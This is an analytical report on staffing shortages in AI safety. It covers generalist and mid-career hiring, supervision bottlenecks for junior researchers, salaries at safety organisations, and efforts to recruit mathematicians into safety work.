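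Several senior staff interviewed about the shortage of generalists thought a competent senior professional from outside the field could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build. They saw no obvious shortage of motivated juniors. Their views come from the first of two rounds of interviews that Enisa Ismaili, who is launching a project to close the generalist gap, took part in. That round consisted of seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from staff at field-building and governance organisations. In one case, an organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. The new hire learned the context within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

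One reader of the first round's findings, who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand, doubted that weeks would be enough. The reader thought it would take a great deal of one-to-one mentoring that probably nobody provides, and suspected that people who say otherwise have low standards. The reader also saw a risk for later employers. An accountant who never learns the strategy may be happy to remain an accountant, but another organisation may later hire them for a job that requires strategic judgement because their CV makes them look like an insider.

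The best evidence on what experienced outsiders lack comes from Lateral Workshop, a three-day event planned for 11–13 September 2026 in Berkeley. Two Generator residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, organised it for mid-career and senior professionals. They received more than 700 applications and expanded the event because so many were good. Brinton reports in *Lateral Workshop applications* that most unsuccessful applicants, including the near misses, had not absorbed the field's priorities. He guessed that learning them would not take too long.

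The response shows that many experienced people are interested. It is weaker evidence that they could do the work, because the organisers favoured applicants who already knew the field, deciding to interview nearly everyone who stated its priorities clearly. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals* listed a working knowledge of AI safety among the entry requirements, so even a programme meant to help outsiders in was hard to enter without that knowledge.

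BlueDot Impact tried teaching context directly in *Context Week*, which brought 24 people to Berkeley for four days from 31 August 2026. Some were new to AI safety and some already worked in it. They read primary sources, argued for assigned positions, compared strategies for responding to advanced AI and drafted career plans. To find out whether such a short course is enough, BlueDot would have to follow participants into jobs and ask their managers.

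Supporters of recruiting juniors can also argue that some start contributing quickly. Kairos (2026) reported that its most promising early-career participants now begin to contribute within about 5 to 9 months, compared with the 1 to 3 years it used to assume. It attributed the change mainly to greater urgency, which has led some participants to drop out of university. But the estimate covers only perhaps the top 10% of participants in one programme and the top 30% in another, and it includes future researchers as well as generalists.

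Nine months is too short to prepare a junior for some jobs. Apollo Research advertised for a head of communications with at least seven or eight years of senior experience, and Encode, an advocacy group, wanted closer to ten years from a chief operating officer. These requirements seem reasonable, because a poor leader can wreck a small organisation. For such posts, an experienced outsider is the better choice, provided a colleague who knows the field has time to teach them. A junior who knows the field is better suited to being an assistant programme manager or a chief of staff to someone experienced, where a supervisor can catch mistakes and the junior can learn to manage by watching.

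### Inviting people in mid-career

Fellowships suit few people in mid-career. Someone with a good job would have to resign, accept a large pay cut and spend three months on a course with nothing guaranteed afterwards. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post from 2026, argues that AI safety should instead approach such people directly. Recruiters can judge them by years of visible work, and many have already done the kind of communications, operations and management work that the field needs. The post estimates that they could learn the AI safety part "to a reasonable degree" from a week of reading and a weekend workshop.

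Under the proposal, recruiters identify people by their track record and, without waiting for applications, invite them to a short workshop meant to interest them in the field. Those who decide to move receive a career transition grant, which pays for the change and is also a sign that they are wanted. Recruiters then match each newcomer with advisers or a cofounder who knows AI safety well. This combines the newcomer's ability to get things done with the partner's judgement about what is worth doing.

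Praxis tried the invitation and the workshop in August 2026. Chanden Climaco and Saul Munn searched competition results for the best debaters of recent years and invited them to a weekend in Berkeley. They expected 40, including 20 national champions. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, which announced the event, lists speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Coefficient Giving. The debaters were given advance reading that included *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and then had two days of talks and discussion. The organisers have since helped interested participants with applications.

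The organisers of Praxis do not seem to have published how many of the debaters changed jobs. The workshop shows that champions in an unrelated activity will give up a weekend when someone invites them personally. But it is a poor test of the rest of the argument, because mid-career recruits are supposed to be valuable for having already done the jobs the field needs to fill, and the organisers chose these people for winning debates. A workshop for hospital administrators or conference managers would be less glamorous but a better test.

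One reader of the proposal worried instead that debaters might argue very persuasively for the wrong strategy. The reader expected the main benefit to come later, as ideas about AI risk spread among other debaters. The reader also defended some of the obstacles the proposal would remove, because people who struggle into the field without help have shown that they are committed, and competition results don't show who shares the mission. The reader conceded that family responsibilities would stop some people however committed they were.

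That concession matters a good deal in mid-career, when many people have children and a mortgage. If entering the field is expensive, the people who enter will be those with savings as well as commitment. A transition grant reduces the financial obstacle but still tests commitment, because the recipient has to leave a career to use it.

The matching step is harder to assess. Under the proposal, organisers should introduce many areas of AI safety but leave out the field's internal disputes, to avoid boring participants. The proposal's critic thought people rarely come to understand how others in the field see the world without help. Participants who haven't heard about the disputes will depend heavily on their cofounders' judgement. The arrangement also needs knowledgeable cofounders, who belong to a small group already in demand.

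Some smaller experiments require less commitment. LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* offers meetups and co-working sessions where mid-career professionals work on real problems alongside people already in the field, so they can find out whether they like the work without first quitting their jobs.

### Whether employers search badly

Everything so far assumes that suitable people are scarce, but employers may instead be defining their jobs badly, looking in too few places and rejecting people who could do the work. The second round of interviews in which Ismaili took part supports some of this. It covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven leaders or recruiters already in the field. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, policy and operations, called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they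 had attempted.

One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including eight hours of work tests. Another reached the last interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer did not know the candidate's earlier answers. Five people described adverts that combined several different jobs, apparently because an organisation had collected all the work nobody was doing. Four said that job titles did not match those used elsewhere, which makes the adverts hard for specialists to find. Seven eventually felt unable to keep trying.

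The sample almost certainly overstates the problem. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the first findings, which described a broken route into the field. People who had found a job easily had less reason to reply. The interviewers were themselves trying to move into AI safety at their own expense. They did not separate people who had succeeded from those still searching, so the study cannot show what share of able applicants employers turn away.

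The employers' own accounts are harder to dismiss. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions about values that in practice tested whether candidates had attended the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the right vocabulary. Such questions could screen out newcomers who care a great deal about AI risk and let through indifferent candidates who have read the right blogs. In the first round, employers had disagreed about what to look for. Some put commitment first and expected to teach the rest, while others put competence first and thought that anyone who applied at AI safety salaries was probably committed enough.

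One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 applicants per round who appeared ready to advance. That is hard to reconcile with the other employer's figure of 0 to 5, unless the two had very different jobs or standards in mind. But another organisation found that candidates with impressive operational backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Work trials would therefore probably have ruled out some of the 20, and some applicants rejected on the basis of their CVs might have passed.

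This suggests using short work tests early in the process, which most of the employers in the first round already relied on for operations roles. The tests need to measure the skills the job requires. One candidate described a test built around different skills from those in the job description. Slow processes also waste a lot of applicants' time. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for a job, they spend 2,000 hours in total, only four of them by the successful candidate. Even if nine in ten let an AI tool do the work, the other 50 still spend 200 hours, or five working weeks.

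One interviewee, a technology professional, suggested making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement, as some large companies do. This would suit a payroll job, but it would work less well for hiring a head of programmes, because 80,000 Hours reports that the best candidate for an AI safety job is often much better than the second best. The employer has to weigh that gap against the months of work lost while the post is empty.

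The usual advice to applicants, to write in public, does not help much with these problems. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) is sceptical of it, and Ben West, who was hiring generalists, agreed in a reply. A good blog post is weak evidence that its author can run a conference. People who give up on AI safety don't necessarily go back to their old jobs. A communications executive with more than twenty years' experience warned Kairos and Constellation that such people take jobs in corporate AI ethics or governance, where the adverts are clearer.

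Real scarcity and bad searching probably both contribute. Qualified people seem rare for jobs that depend on knowing the field. For ordinary operations jobs, the evidence of unfilled posts is thinner, and the complaints about screening are more convincing. One small, established research organisation told the first-round interviewers that operations hiring was not one of its main problems, since it had just filled a post through a referral. Referrals work well for organisations that have them, but they miss better candidates outside the network.

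### Organisers from other movements

Employers may also be overlooking people who already do this work elsewhere, such as in public health or in the environmental, labour and religious movements that a commenter mentioned to Zurek. A public health veteran of more than twenty years had heard from several people in AI safety that former government staff were too rigid and rule-bound. This veteran replied that public health workers constantly have to design responses to new problems without enough information or money. AI safety generalists seem to do similar work.

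Some AI safety jobs require these skills. Encode wanted a policy adviser who could write a coalition letter and get twenty organisations to sign it, from religious groups to workers' rights groups. A union or church organiser may well have done this several times and would know whom to call.

Felix de Simone began his career in environmental policy and became an organising director at PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. He told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. Recruits from other movements bring such convictions along with their skills. De Simone's distrust of industry would serve a protest group well but might cause friction at an organisation whose work depends on cooperation with AI companies.

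Sources disagree about how far to go in this direction. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that part of the field should go out to unions, churches and town halls and form coalitions with movements with overlapping aims. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* opposes taking positions on unrelated issues, arguing that this wastes credibility with people who are not yet persuaded. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubts that arguments about losing control of AI can sustain a mass movement, and expects such a movement to rely on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment instead.

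These objections apply more to alliances than to hiring. An organisation can employ a former union organiser to recruit volunteers without adopting a union's positions. It would then benefit less from the organiser's old contacts, who may expect something in return, but it would still have someone who knows how to run a campaign.

The move also takes people away from other valuable work. A reader of a post on AI safety careers asked why someone who had spent a decade feeding the homeless should give it up. Anyone who thinks AI poses the greater risk has an answer, but the recruit's counterfactual impact is still the good they do in AI safety minus the good they would have done in their old job. Environmental campaigns and health departments may well have more trouble replacing their best people than AI safety recruiters tend to assume.

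### What the Generator Residency has produced

In April, Kairos and Constellation proposed the Generator Residency as the remedy. It ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026 with 27 residents, who received $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. They spent the first weeks meeting people and refining project ideas, then carried out a project with a budget and with advice from experienced generalists. The two organisations hoped to place most of the job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months of the residency's end, or by late August 2027.

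Kairos called the first cohort successful in an advert for someone to lead the programme, but it seems to have published no placement figures, so only the projects can be judged so far. Praxis and Lateral Workshop came out of the residency. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, found that new managers usually get no training, and started a workshop series for them. Matt Handzel and Eliana Du worked as chiefs of staff to experienced leaders. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a shared directory that lets organisations search for people who have applied to one another's programmes and jobs. Talent Commons is now the first major project of a new team at Kairos, and several other organisations are trying it out.

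The residents evidently got useful things done in less than three months, which supports the view that capable people can contribute quickly. But most of their projects involved recruiting, training or placing other people. Such work is useful only if the people it eventually helps go on to reduce risks from AI, and it will take longer than a summer to find out whether they do.

It is also unclear how many residents needed the programme. For example, Dillon Nguyen was already co-president of Stanford's AI safety group. The founders of Gen Stream, a one-week London course for about 15 junior generalists, describe Generator as a programme for people who are already experienced. They have an interest in saying so, since their own course is meant for less experienced people. If they are right, the untested juniors whom Topaz and colleagues worried about still have few places to prove themselves.

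A high placement rate would also need careful interpretation if Kairos hired several of its own residents, because the rate would then partly measure how fast Kairos is growing. Kairos received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and has opened ten jobs, with salaries for generalists starting at $105,000. Jobs at organisations that neither Kairos nor Constellation runs would be better evidence of wider demand for the people they trained.

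## The case for senior researchers and engineers

Junior researchers need a mentor to tell them whether their research is any good. A good programme manager can find them a mentor, a desk and a stipend, but can't judge the research. Employers of technical staff report a shortage of people experienced enough to give that feedback.

Most of the evidence comes from 23 interviews that MATS Research conducted in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman did all the interviews and wrote the report, with guidance from Ryan Kidd. He spoke mainly to team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers at frontier labs, non-profits, safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. MATS chose the organisations based on its own knowledge of the field. Only a few of the interviews concerned governance.

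Teichman called the result a synthesis of impressions, and he rarely said how many interviewees held a view. MATS also has an interest in his conclusion that fellowships are crucial to hiring. It gains less from his main finding, that employers can't absorb many of the people fellowships train.

### How a shortage of supervisors keeps juniors out

A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the mentoring gets worse. An employer that hires people faster than its senior researchers can mentor them overwhelms its existing staff. Many employers therefore hire only people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute at once. Juniors who would be very good after a year of mentoring don't get hired, so they don't become mentors themselves, and the shortage of mentors tends to persist.

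The shortage also affects how employers judge applicants, because a bad hire uses up supervision they can't spare. They rely most on having worked with someone, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know, and less on credentials, interviews and even publications. This favors fellows, whose mentors have watched them for months, over equally good people from outside the field.

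The interviewees suggested several ways to find juniors who can work independently. Some thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce little research but would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. Ordinary academic references are little use, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS also proposed that mentors rate every fellow on the same scale for research taste, speed, communication and independence.

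Better selection would help employers get more from their current supervisors, but it would not add supervisors. Supervision also doesn't limit hiring everywhere. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them, and another senior researcher would not change those limits.

### How demand has changed since 2021

In 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, publicly appealed for engineers to work on AI safety. He wrote that safety teams wanted to interview anyone who could make a substantial contribution to a major machine learning library. By 2024 the labs were telling MATS that they wanted experienced iterators, researchers who run experiments quickly on existing agendas.

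MATS began its 2024 interviews partly to check a common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders. It found that this was true mostly of mid-sized organisations. In late 2025, its main finding about technical organisations in general was that they lacked senior people. The two rounds had different interviewers and probably different interviewees, so we can't use them to measure how much the shortage grew.

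Employers still preferred iterators in late 2025, but they expected AI to take over much of the daily work of running experiments, and they expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years. MATS told a reader that labs now wanted a mix of connector and iterator, or at least an iterator with extremely good research taste. Research taste is the ability to spot promising questions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. The interviewees considered it perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach.

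These forecasts may be wrong. When the same reader asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked them.

The labs also separate research from implementation. Researchers test new safety methods, and implementers build them into products. Implementers must ensure that a change that reduces harmful answers doesn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody outside a frontier lab can properly study implementation. It requires senior software skills that take years in industry to develop, and the labs fill most of the posts from their own engineering staff. MATS suggested giving fellows a large shared codebase to practise on, which would at least teach them to navigate other people's code.

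In governance, employers most lacked people who had both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. They also needed to get on with people who disagreed with them and to accept partial wins. MATS concluded that much of this can't be learned by reading and recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. The advice is plausible, though it is based on the smallest part of the sample.

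### Whether AI tools favour senior engineers

Teichman's interviewees thought AI tools were raising the standard for new hires. Senior engineers notice when an AI agent has designed something badly and correct it. Juniors often accept the bad design, which somebody later has to rewrite.

If that is right, AI tools make supervision more expensive. Suppose a senior engineer produces *S* units of work a year alone, and a junior produces *j* units but takes up a fraction *s* of the senior's time. In the first year, hiring the junior changes the team's output by

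*j* − *sS*

With *S* = 10, *j* = 3 and *s* = ¼, the team gains half a unit. Now suppose AI triples the senior's output and only doubles the junior's. The junior produces 6 units but costs the senior 7.5, so the team loses 1.5 units by hiring someone who has become twice as productive. Had the tools tripled both outputs, hiring the junior would still have paid. (The calculation leaves out the best reason to hire juniors, which is what they can do in later years.)

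Studies of programmers disagree about who gains more from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026) reports that Simone Daniotti and colleagues analysed more than 30 million contributions from about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive. The data end in 2024, before AI agents that work alone for long periods were common.

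*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covered later tools and more than 100,000 developers, and found larger effects among the less active ones. A less active developer could be a beginner or a senior engineer who spends the day in meetings, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The paper also found, more importantly for supervision, that developers who adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes but released only 30% more software. It attributes the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code before it goes into a product.

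Juniors who use AI agents may give their supervisors much more work to check. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) points to this problem in open-source software, where volunteers have to review novices' submissions.

The advantage of experience may also level off fairly early. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. Users who seemed to be novices at the task achieved verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those at intermediate level or above. Most of the gain came from gaining a working grasp of the subject, and mastery added only a little. Anthropic sells the agent, and its model Claude judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, so some users may have been rated as novices because their sessions went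 badly. The result still suggests that juniors need to become competent at a particular kind of problem, which takes much less time than becoming senior. It also means that a veteran programmer may start as a novice in AI safety.

Evidence is mixed on whether junior developers accept AI code too readily. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, describes a study in which more experienced developers accepted more of its agent's code. They may get better code because they give better instructions, or they may trust the agent more.

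Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One reported that juniors were asking fewer questions, and a senior engineer thought AI tools were making juniors more productive and bolder. Fewer questions leave seniors more time, but juniors may miss the conversations that teach judgement. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something clever in a dangerous way, as a very talented junior might, and only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

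### Where senior people could come from

A professor who takes up AI safety can bring a whole research group along. Professors already know how to choose problems and how to supervise and train junior researchers. Most would have to learn which problems matter for safety, and some would need to learn how today's models work. Few want to give up a university post, so the obvious way to attract them is to offer money and computing power for research they can do where they are.

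The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, an international fund launched in July 2025, welcomed proposals from people new to AI alignment. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available, or about £450,000 per project. The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

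So established academics will apply when a funder offers enough. It is less clear how much of their time a grant buys, or whether they will keep working on the subject after the grant ends. The AI Security Institute had promised another round for summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* later stated that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who takes on a PhD student needs several years of funding and can't plan around a scheme that may not return.

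Machine learning engineers in industry know how to build reliable software and work in large codebases, which is what the labs' implementation teams need. They would have to learn how to design experiments with uncertain outcomes and why particular safety problems matter. In 2024 MATS estimated that retraining an iterator from the general job market could take six months or more. Better AI tools may have reduced the time needed to learn the coding, but probably not the judgement. These engineers already earn good salaries, so a non-profit has to offer competitive pay as well as an interesting problem.

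Researchers who now make AI more capable need the least technical retraining, because they already train and test the most advanced models. They may have thought much less about how such models could cause a catastrophe, and some won't accept that the risk is serious. The easiest move is to a safety team at the same company, where they keep their pay, shares and access to models. But Coefficient Giving argues that many staff at frontier companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

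Recruiting them may also help by taking people away from work that speeds up AI. This benefit is probably small for an ordinary researcher, because the company can hire a replacement, but it could be larger for the very best. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) argues that two very good researchers can't replace one with a better sense of which experiments to run, because a lab has enough computing power for only a limited number of experiments.

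The remaining group is researchers already in AI safety who could become managers. A research manager helps juniors plan their work, notices when they are stuck and coordinates the project, while the mentor decides where the research should go. If a mentor has eight hours a week for supervision and each junior needs two, the mentor can take four juniors. If a manager takes over one of each junior's two hours, the mentor can take eight. One manager can do this for several mentors.

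Few people want to be research managers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) explains that people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. It adds that a research manager need not be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job very well. The article draws heavily on a conversation with Kidd, so it is not independent of MATS's evidence. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* ranks wanting to help others first and treats knowledge of AI safety as something a manager can learn.

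*Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* recommends working as a fellowship's research manager to researchers who haven't yet found a full-time post. Its author, who had managed six research groups on one programme, argues that about three months of this work could help a research career more than the same time spent on independent research. This is a sensible way to fill short contracts, but researchers at that stage can take over only the planning and coaching. The fellows will still need a senior researcher to judge their ideas.

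### What senior people earn

Epoch AI roughly estimates that a postdoc earns about $50,000 a year, while a few stars at frontier labs earn more than $30 million and most of their colleagues earn around $1 million. Much of the pay at a lab can be in shares, which job adverts leave out. The other salaries below come from Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), Resolution's *Research Engineer*, Center for AI Safety's *Research Manager*, Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety* and FAR AI's *Research Scientist*. The FAR AI advert is undated, so its figures may be old.

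| Employer or source | Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Postdoc (estimate) | About $50,000 |
| FAR AI | Research scientist | $80,000–175,000 |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Research manager | $100,000–145,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research manager | $170,000–260,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher or engineer | $350,000 |
| Resolution | Research engineer, in person | $236,000–930,000 |

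Resolution, the new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, offers a senior engineer $451,000, more than Anthropic's advertised salary. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says its pay is well above non-profit and academic norms but won't match the shares that frontier labs give their staff. Those shares probably discourage employees from leaving before they have received them all, though someone who has already sold some may be able to afford a lower salary elsewhere.

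Coefficient Giving has encouraged the organisations it funds to consider higher salaries to compete for top people. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that scientific institutions should instead build collaborative organisations around a mission. A non-profit can raise salaries and also build around a mission, but it needn't match what AI labs pay their top researchers.

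Epoch AI's explanation of that pay shows why. A small difference in ability can produce a huge difference in pay when one person's work reaches an enormous market and several slightly weaker people can't replace it. A lab researcher's idea may improve a product with almost a billion users. A mentor, by contrast, can help only a few people at a time, and two good mentors can help twice as many. Resolution's top engineering grade costs about as much as two of its senior engineers. An employer that mainly needs supervisors should usually hire the two senior engineers, while one that needs a new research agenda may do better with the top-grade hire.

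Research managers at the two organisations in the table earn less than a senior engineer at Resolution. If managers can double the number of juniors a mentor supervises, some employers are paying managers too little.

### Moving seniors from one safety organisation to another

A non-profit that raises its salaries may attract people who already work in AI safety. Hiring them moves the shortage to another organisation without adding senior researchers to the field.

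Resolution is a good test of this objection. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, another safety research group, founded it in May 2026, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*. The institute had offered Alignment Project recipients that team's support. Of Resolution's $160 million, $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Unless that condition separates people new to the field from those moving between safety groups, Resolution could hire successfully without adding anyone to the field.

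A transfer can still be useful if the person gets more done in the new job. A senior researcher whose employer has a hiring freeze may have time to mentor four juniors but no juniors to mentor. If that researcher moves to an organisation with money and open posts, the field gains four junior places. If the researcher was already mentoring four people, the move only shifts those places, and four projects may lose their supervisor partway through.

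The effect also depends on who fills the old post. The previous employer might promote a capable junior, who becomes a supervisor sooner than expected, or recruit a professor or an engineer from industry. It might also hire from a third safety organisation, which then has a vacancy to fill. The AI Security Institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, so it can attract people from outside the non-profits. In autumn 2026 it was advertising for a workstream lead on the risks of AI agents and inviting interest from possible research directors.

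Competition for the same people can also waste money. If one employer forces another to raise ten salaries by $100,000 each, donors pay an extra $1 million a year for the same ten people. The raises are worth more if some of those people would otherwise have left for jobs making AI more capable, or if the higher pay brings in engineers who could not previously afford to move. A funder considering a large salary budget should therefore ask where the last few senior hires came from and who replaced them in their old jobs.

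## The case for mathematicians and scientists from other disciplines

University mathematics departments are an obvious place to look for senior researchers new to AI safety. Until recently, a tenured mathematician had little reason to leave. In 2026, AI systems began solving problems that mathematicians had built careers on, and some mathematicians started asking what else they could do.

### Why mathematicians became easier to recruit

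In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing conjecture about arrangements of points on an infinite plane. By August OpenAI had released ten more results, from several branches of mathematics and computer science that each take years to master, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, in about six weeks. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code, which computers have checked but people do not yet understand.

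Many young mathematicians now doubt that they will stay in the profession. In October, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs. They had planned only to collect opinions in their own department for a letter to its leaders, according to DeepTech, but the anonymous questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. They asked whether respondents had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics "over the last couple of months". *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the main results.

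| Subject of the question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job with a path to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The respondents were volunteers, and the three students warned that they did not represent all mathematicians. Alarmed people were probably more likely to fill in the form and forward it to friends. The question about staying measured only the direction of change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone about to resign. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8%, about 20 people, had decided to. But almost everyone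 answered before 6 October, weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the mood may be worse now.

Those who do leave mathematics will bring some useful experience. Of the respondents who described how they used AI, 54% had used it to prove specific results. But people who want to leave mathematics aren't necessarily interested in AI safety, and the labs' other teams want to hire them too.

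### Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

The best-known mathematician to change fields is Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto. In late July he won a Fields Medal, the closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize in mathematics. After the ceremony, he said he was starting a job at OpenAI to work on safety. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, a profile for The Wall Street Journal, reports that Tsimerman was taking leave from the university. He had already stopped accepting graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he couldn't be sure that mathematics had a future.

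Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that Tsimerman made the move because he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he chose a company because he thinks the best place to work on safety is inside a machine learning lab. Many people in AI safety disagree that a lab is the best place.

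In early August Tsimerman helped organise a meeting of about 40 people at OpenAI's offices on what mathematicians should do once AI surpasses them. One idea they discussed was that the whole field might turn to AI safety. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded with money from Coefficient Giving. He is its scientific director. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* explains that the institute will bypass academic peer review so that it can publish quickly. MAISI gives mathematicians who want to follow him into AI safety an alternative to joining a company.

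His example is weak evidence about what other unhappy mathematicians will do. Before he won the medal, he and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote a paper classifying the ways AI might cause human extinction. Most of his colleagues have probably given the subject far less thought.

### Recruiting mathematicians, informing them and dissuading them

People who approach mathematicians about AI safety may have quite different goals. Some want to recruit them to do safety research. Others want them to hear the arguments about AI risk before accepting a job at a lab, or want to dissuade them from work that speeds up AI. A campaign could achieve any one of these goals and fail at the others.

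Xiaoyu He, a mathematician who has written about AI risk, thinks mathematicians have unusual influence over it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes his reasons: AI's progress in mathematics helps speed up AI research, labs hire many of their staff from universities, and many unsolved safety problems are mathematical. The third reason supports recruiting mathematicians to safety work. The first two support talking even to mathematicians who will never do safety work, since they can decline to help train the models and advise their students about jobs.

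*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong post by an academic mathematician, is mostly about informing people of the risk of extinction from AI. The author wrote that some of the best mathematicians were leaving for OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about that risk. The author called recruiting any of them to alignment research a "stretch goal", and thought it would be much easier to talk a good number of them out of joining a lab than to direct them into useful safety work.

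The author had personally persuaded about 20 people that the chance of catastrophe was above 5%. These conversations relied on existing trust, and the author expected a wider campaign to be riskier and less effective. Changing someone's estimate also may not change their choice of job. Tsimerman is probably more worried than most of those 20 people, and he joined OpenAI because of that worry.

Several readers discussed why the message is hard to deliver. One thought that people struggle to act on advice about what not to do, and that mathematicians would respond better to a positive account of how they could help. Another pointed out that mathematics gives little practice with problems that are easy to make worse, since a failed attempt at a theorem leaves it no harder than before. Someone who joins a lab with good intentions, however, may speed up the technology they fear. The effect of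 dissuading one person also depends on whom the lab hires instead.

Eminent mathematicians can also try to influence governments and the public. In September, 42 mathematicians who are fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president about existential risk from AI. They wanted the president to declare an AI "emergency". Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is advancing, so nobody can dismiss their worry as company hype. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, reports that the society responded with a conference, but doubts that this was what the signatories wanted.

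According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than better theory, especially in the short term. Gowers, who sits on MAISI's scientific advisory panel, still thinks the theory is worth having. He calculates that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average (0.1% of everyone alive). By this calculation, even a small effect would justify the effort, but the 0.1% is an illustration, and nobody knows whether mathematicians can achieve it.

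### Whether AI safety has good problems for mathematicians

In *AI Safety and Mathematics*, a talk for young researchers, Tsimerman said that designing a superintelligent system that behaves safely would be extremely hard, even with perfect security and sensible policy. Mathematicians are trained to define vague words such as "safely" and then work out what follows.

A reader of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* objected that many of the problems are too hard or too badly defined for mathematicians to make progress on. Programs are so varied that most general questions about them have no tractable answer, and mathematicians make progress only where they find enough structure. Other problems have no definition yet. For instance, an AI system may need to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such situation can exist, so someone has to do philosophical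 work to decide what properties the reasoning should have before a mathematician can begin. A working mathematician who had tried some of these problems agreed.

There is also a discouraging precedent for recruiting mathematicians. In about 2012–14 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told people that alignment was a mathematical problem and tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. It later mostly gave up hope of completing its technical programme in time. Another reader asked whether tempting mathematicians with neat problems had ever brought in anyone who would otherwise have stayed away, or produced useful work.

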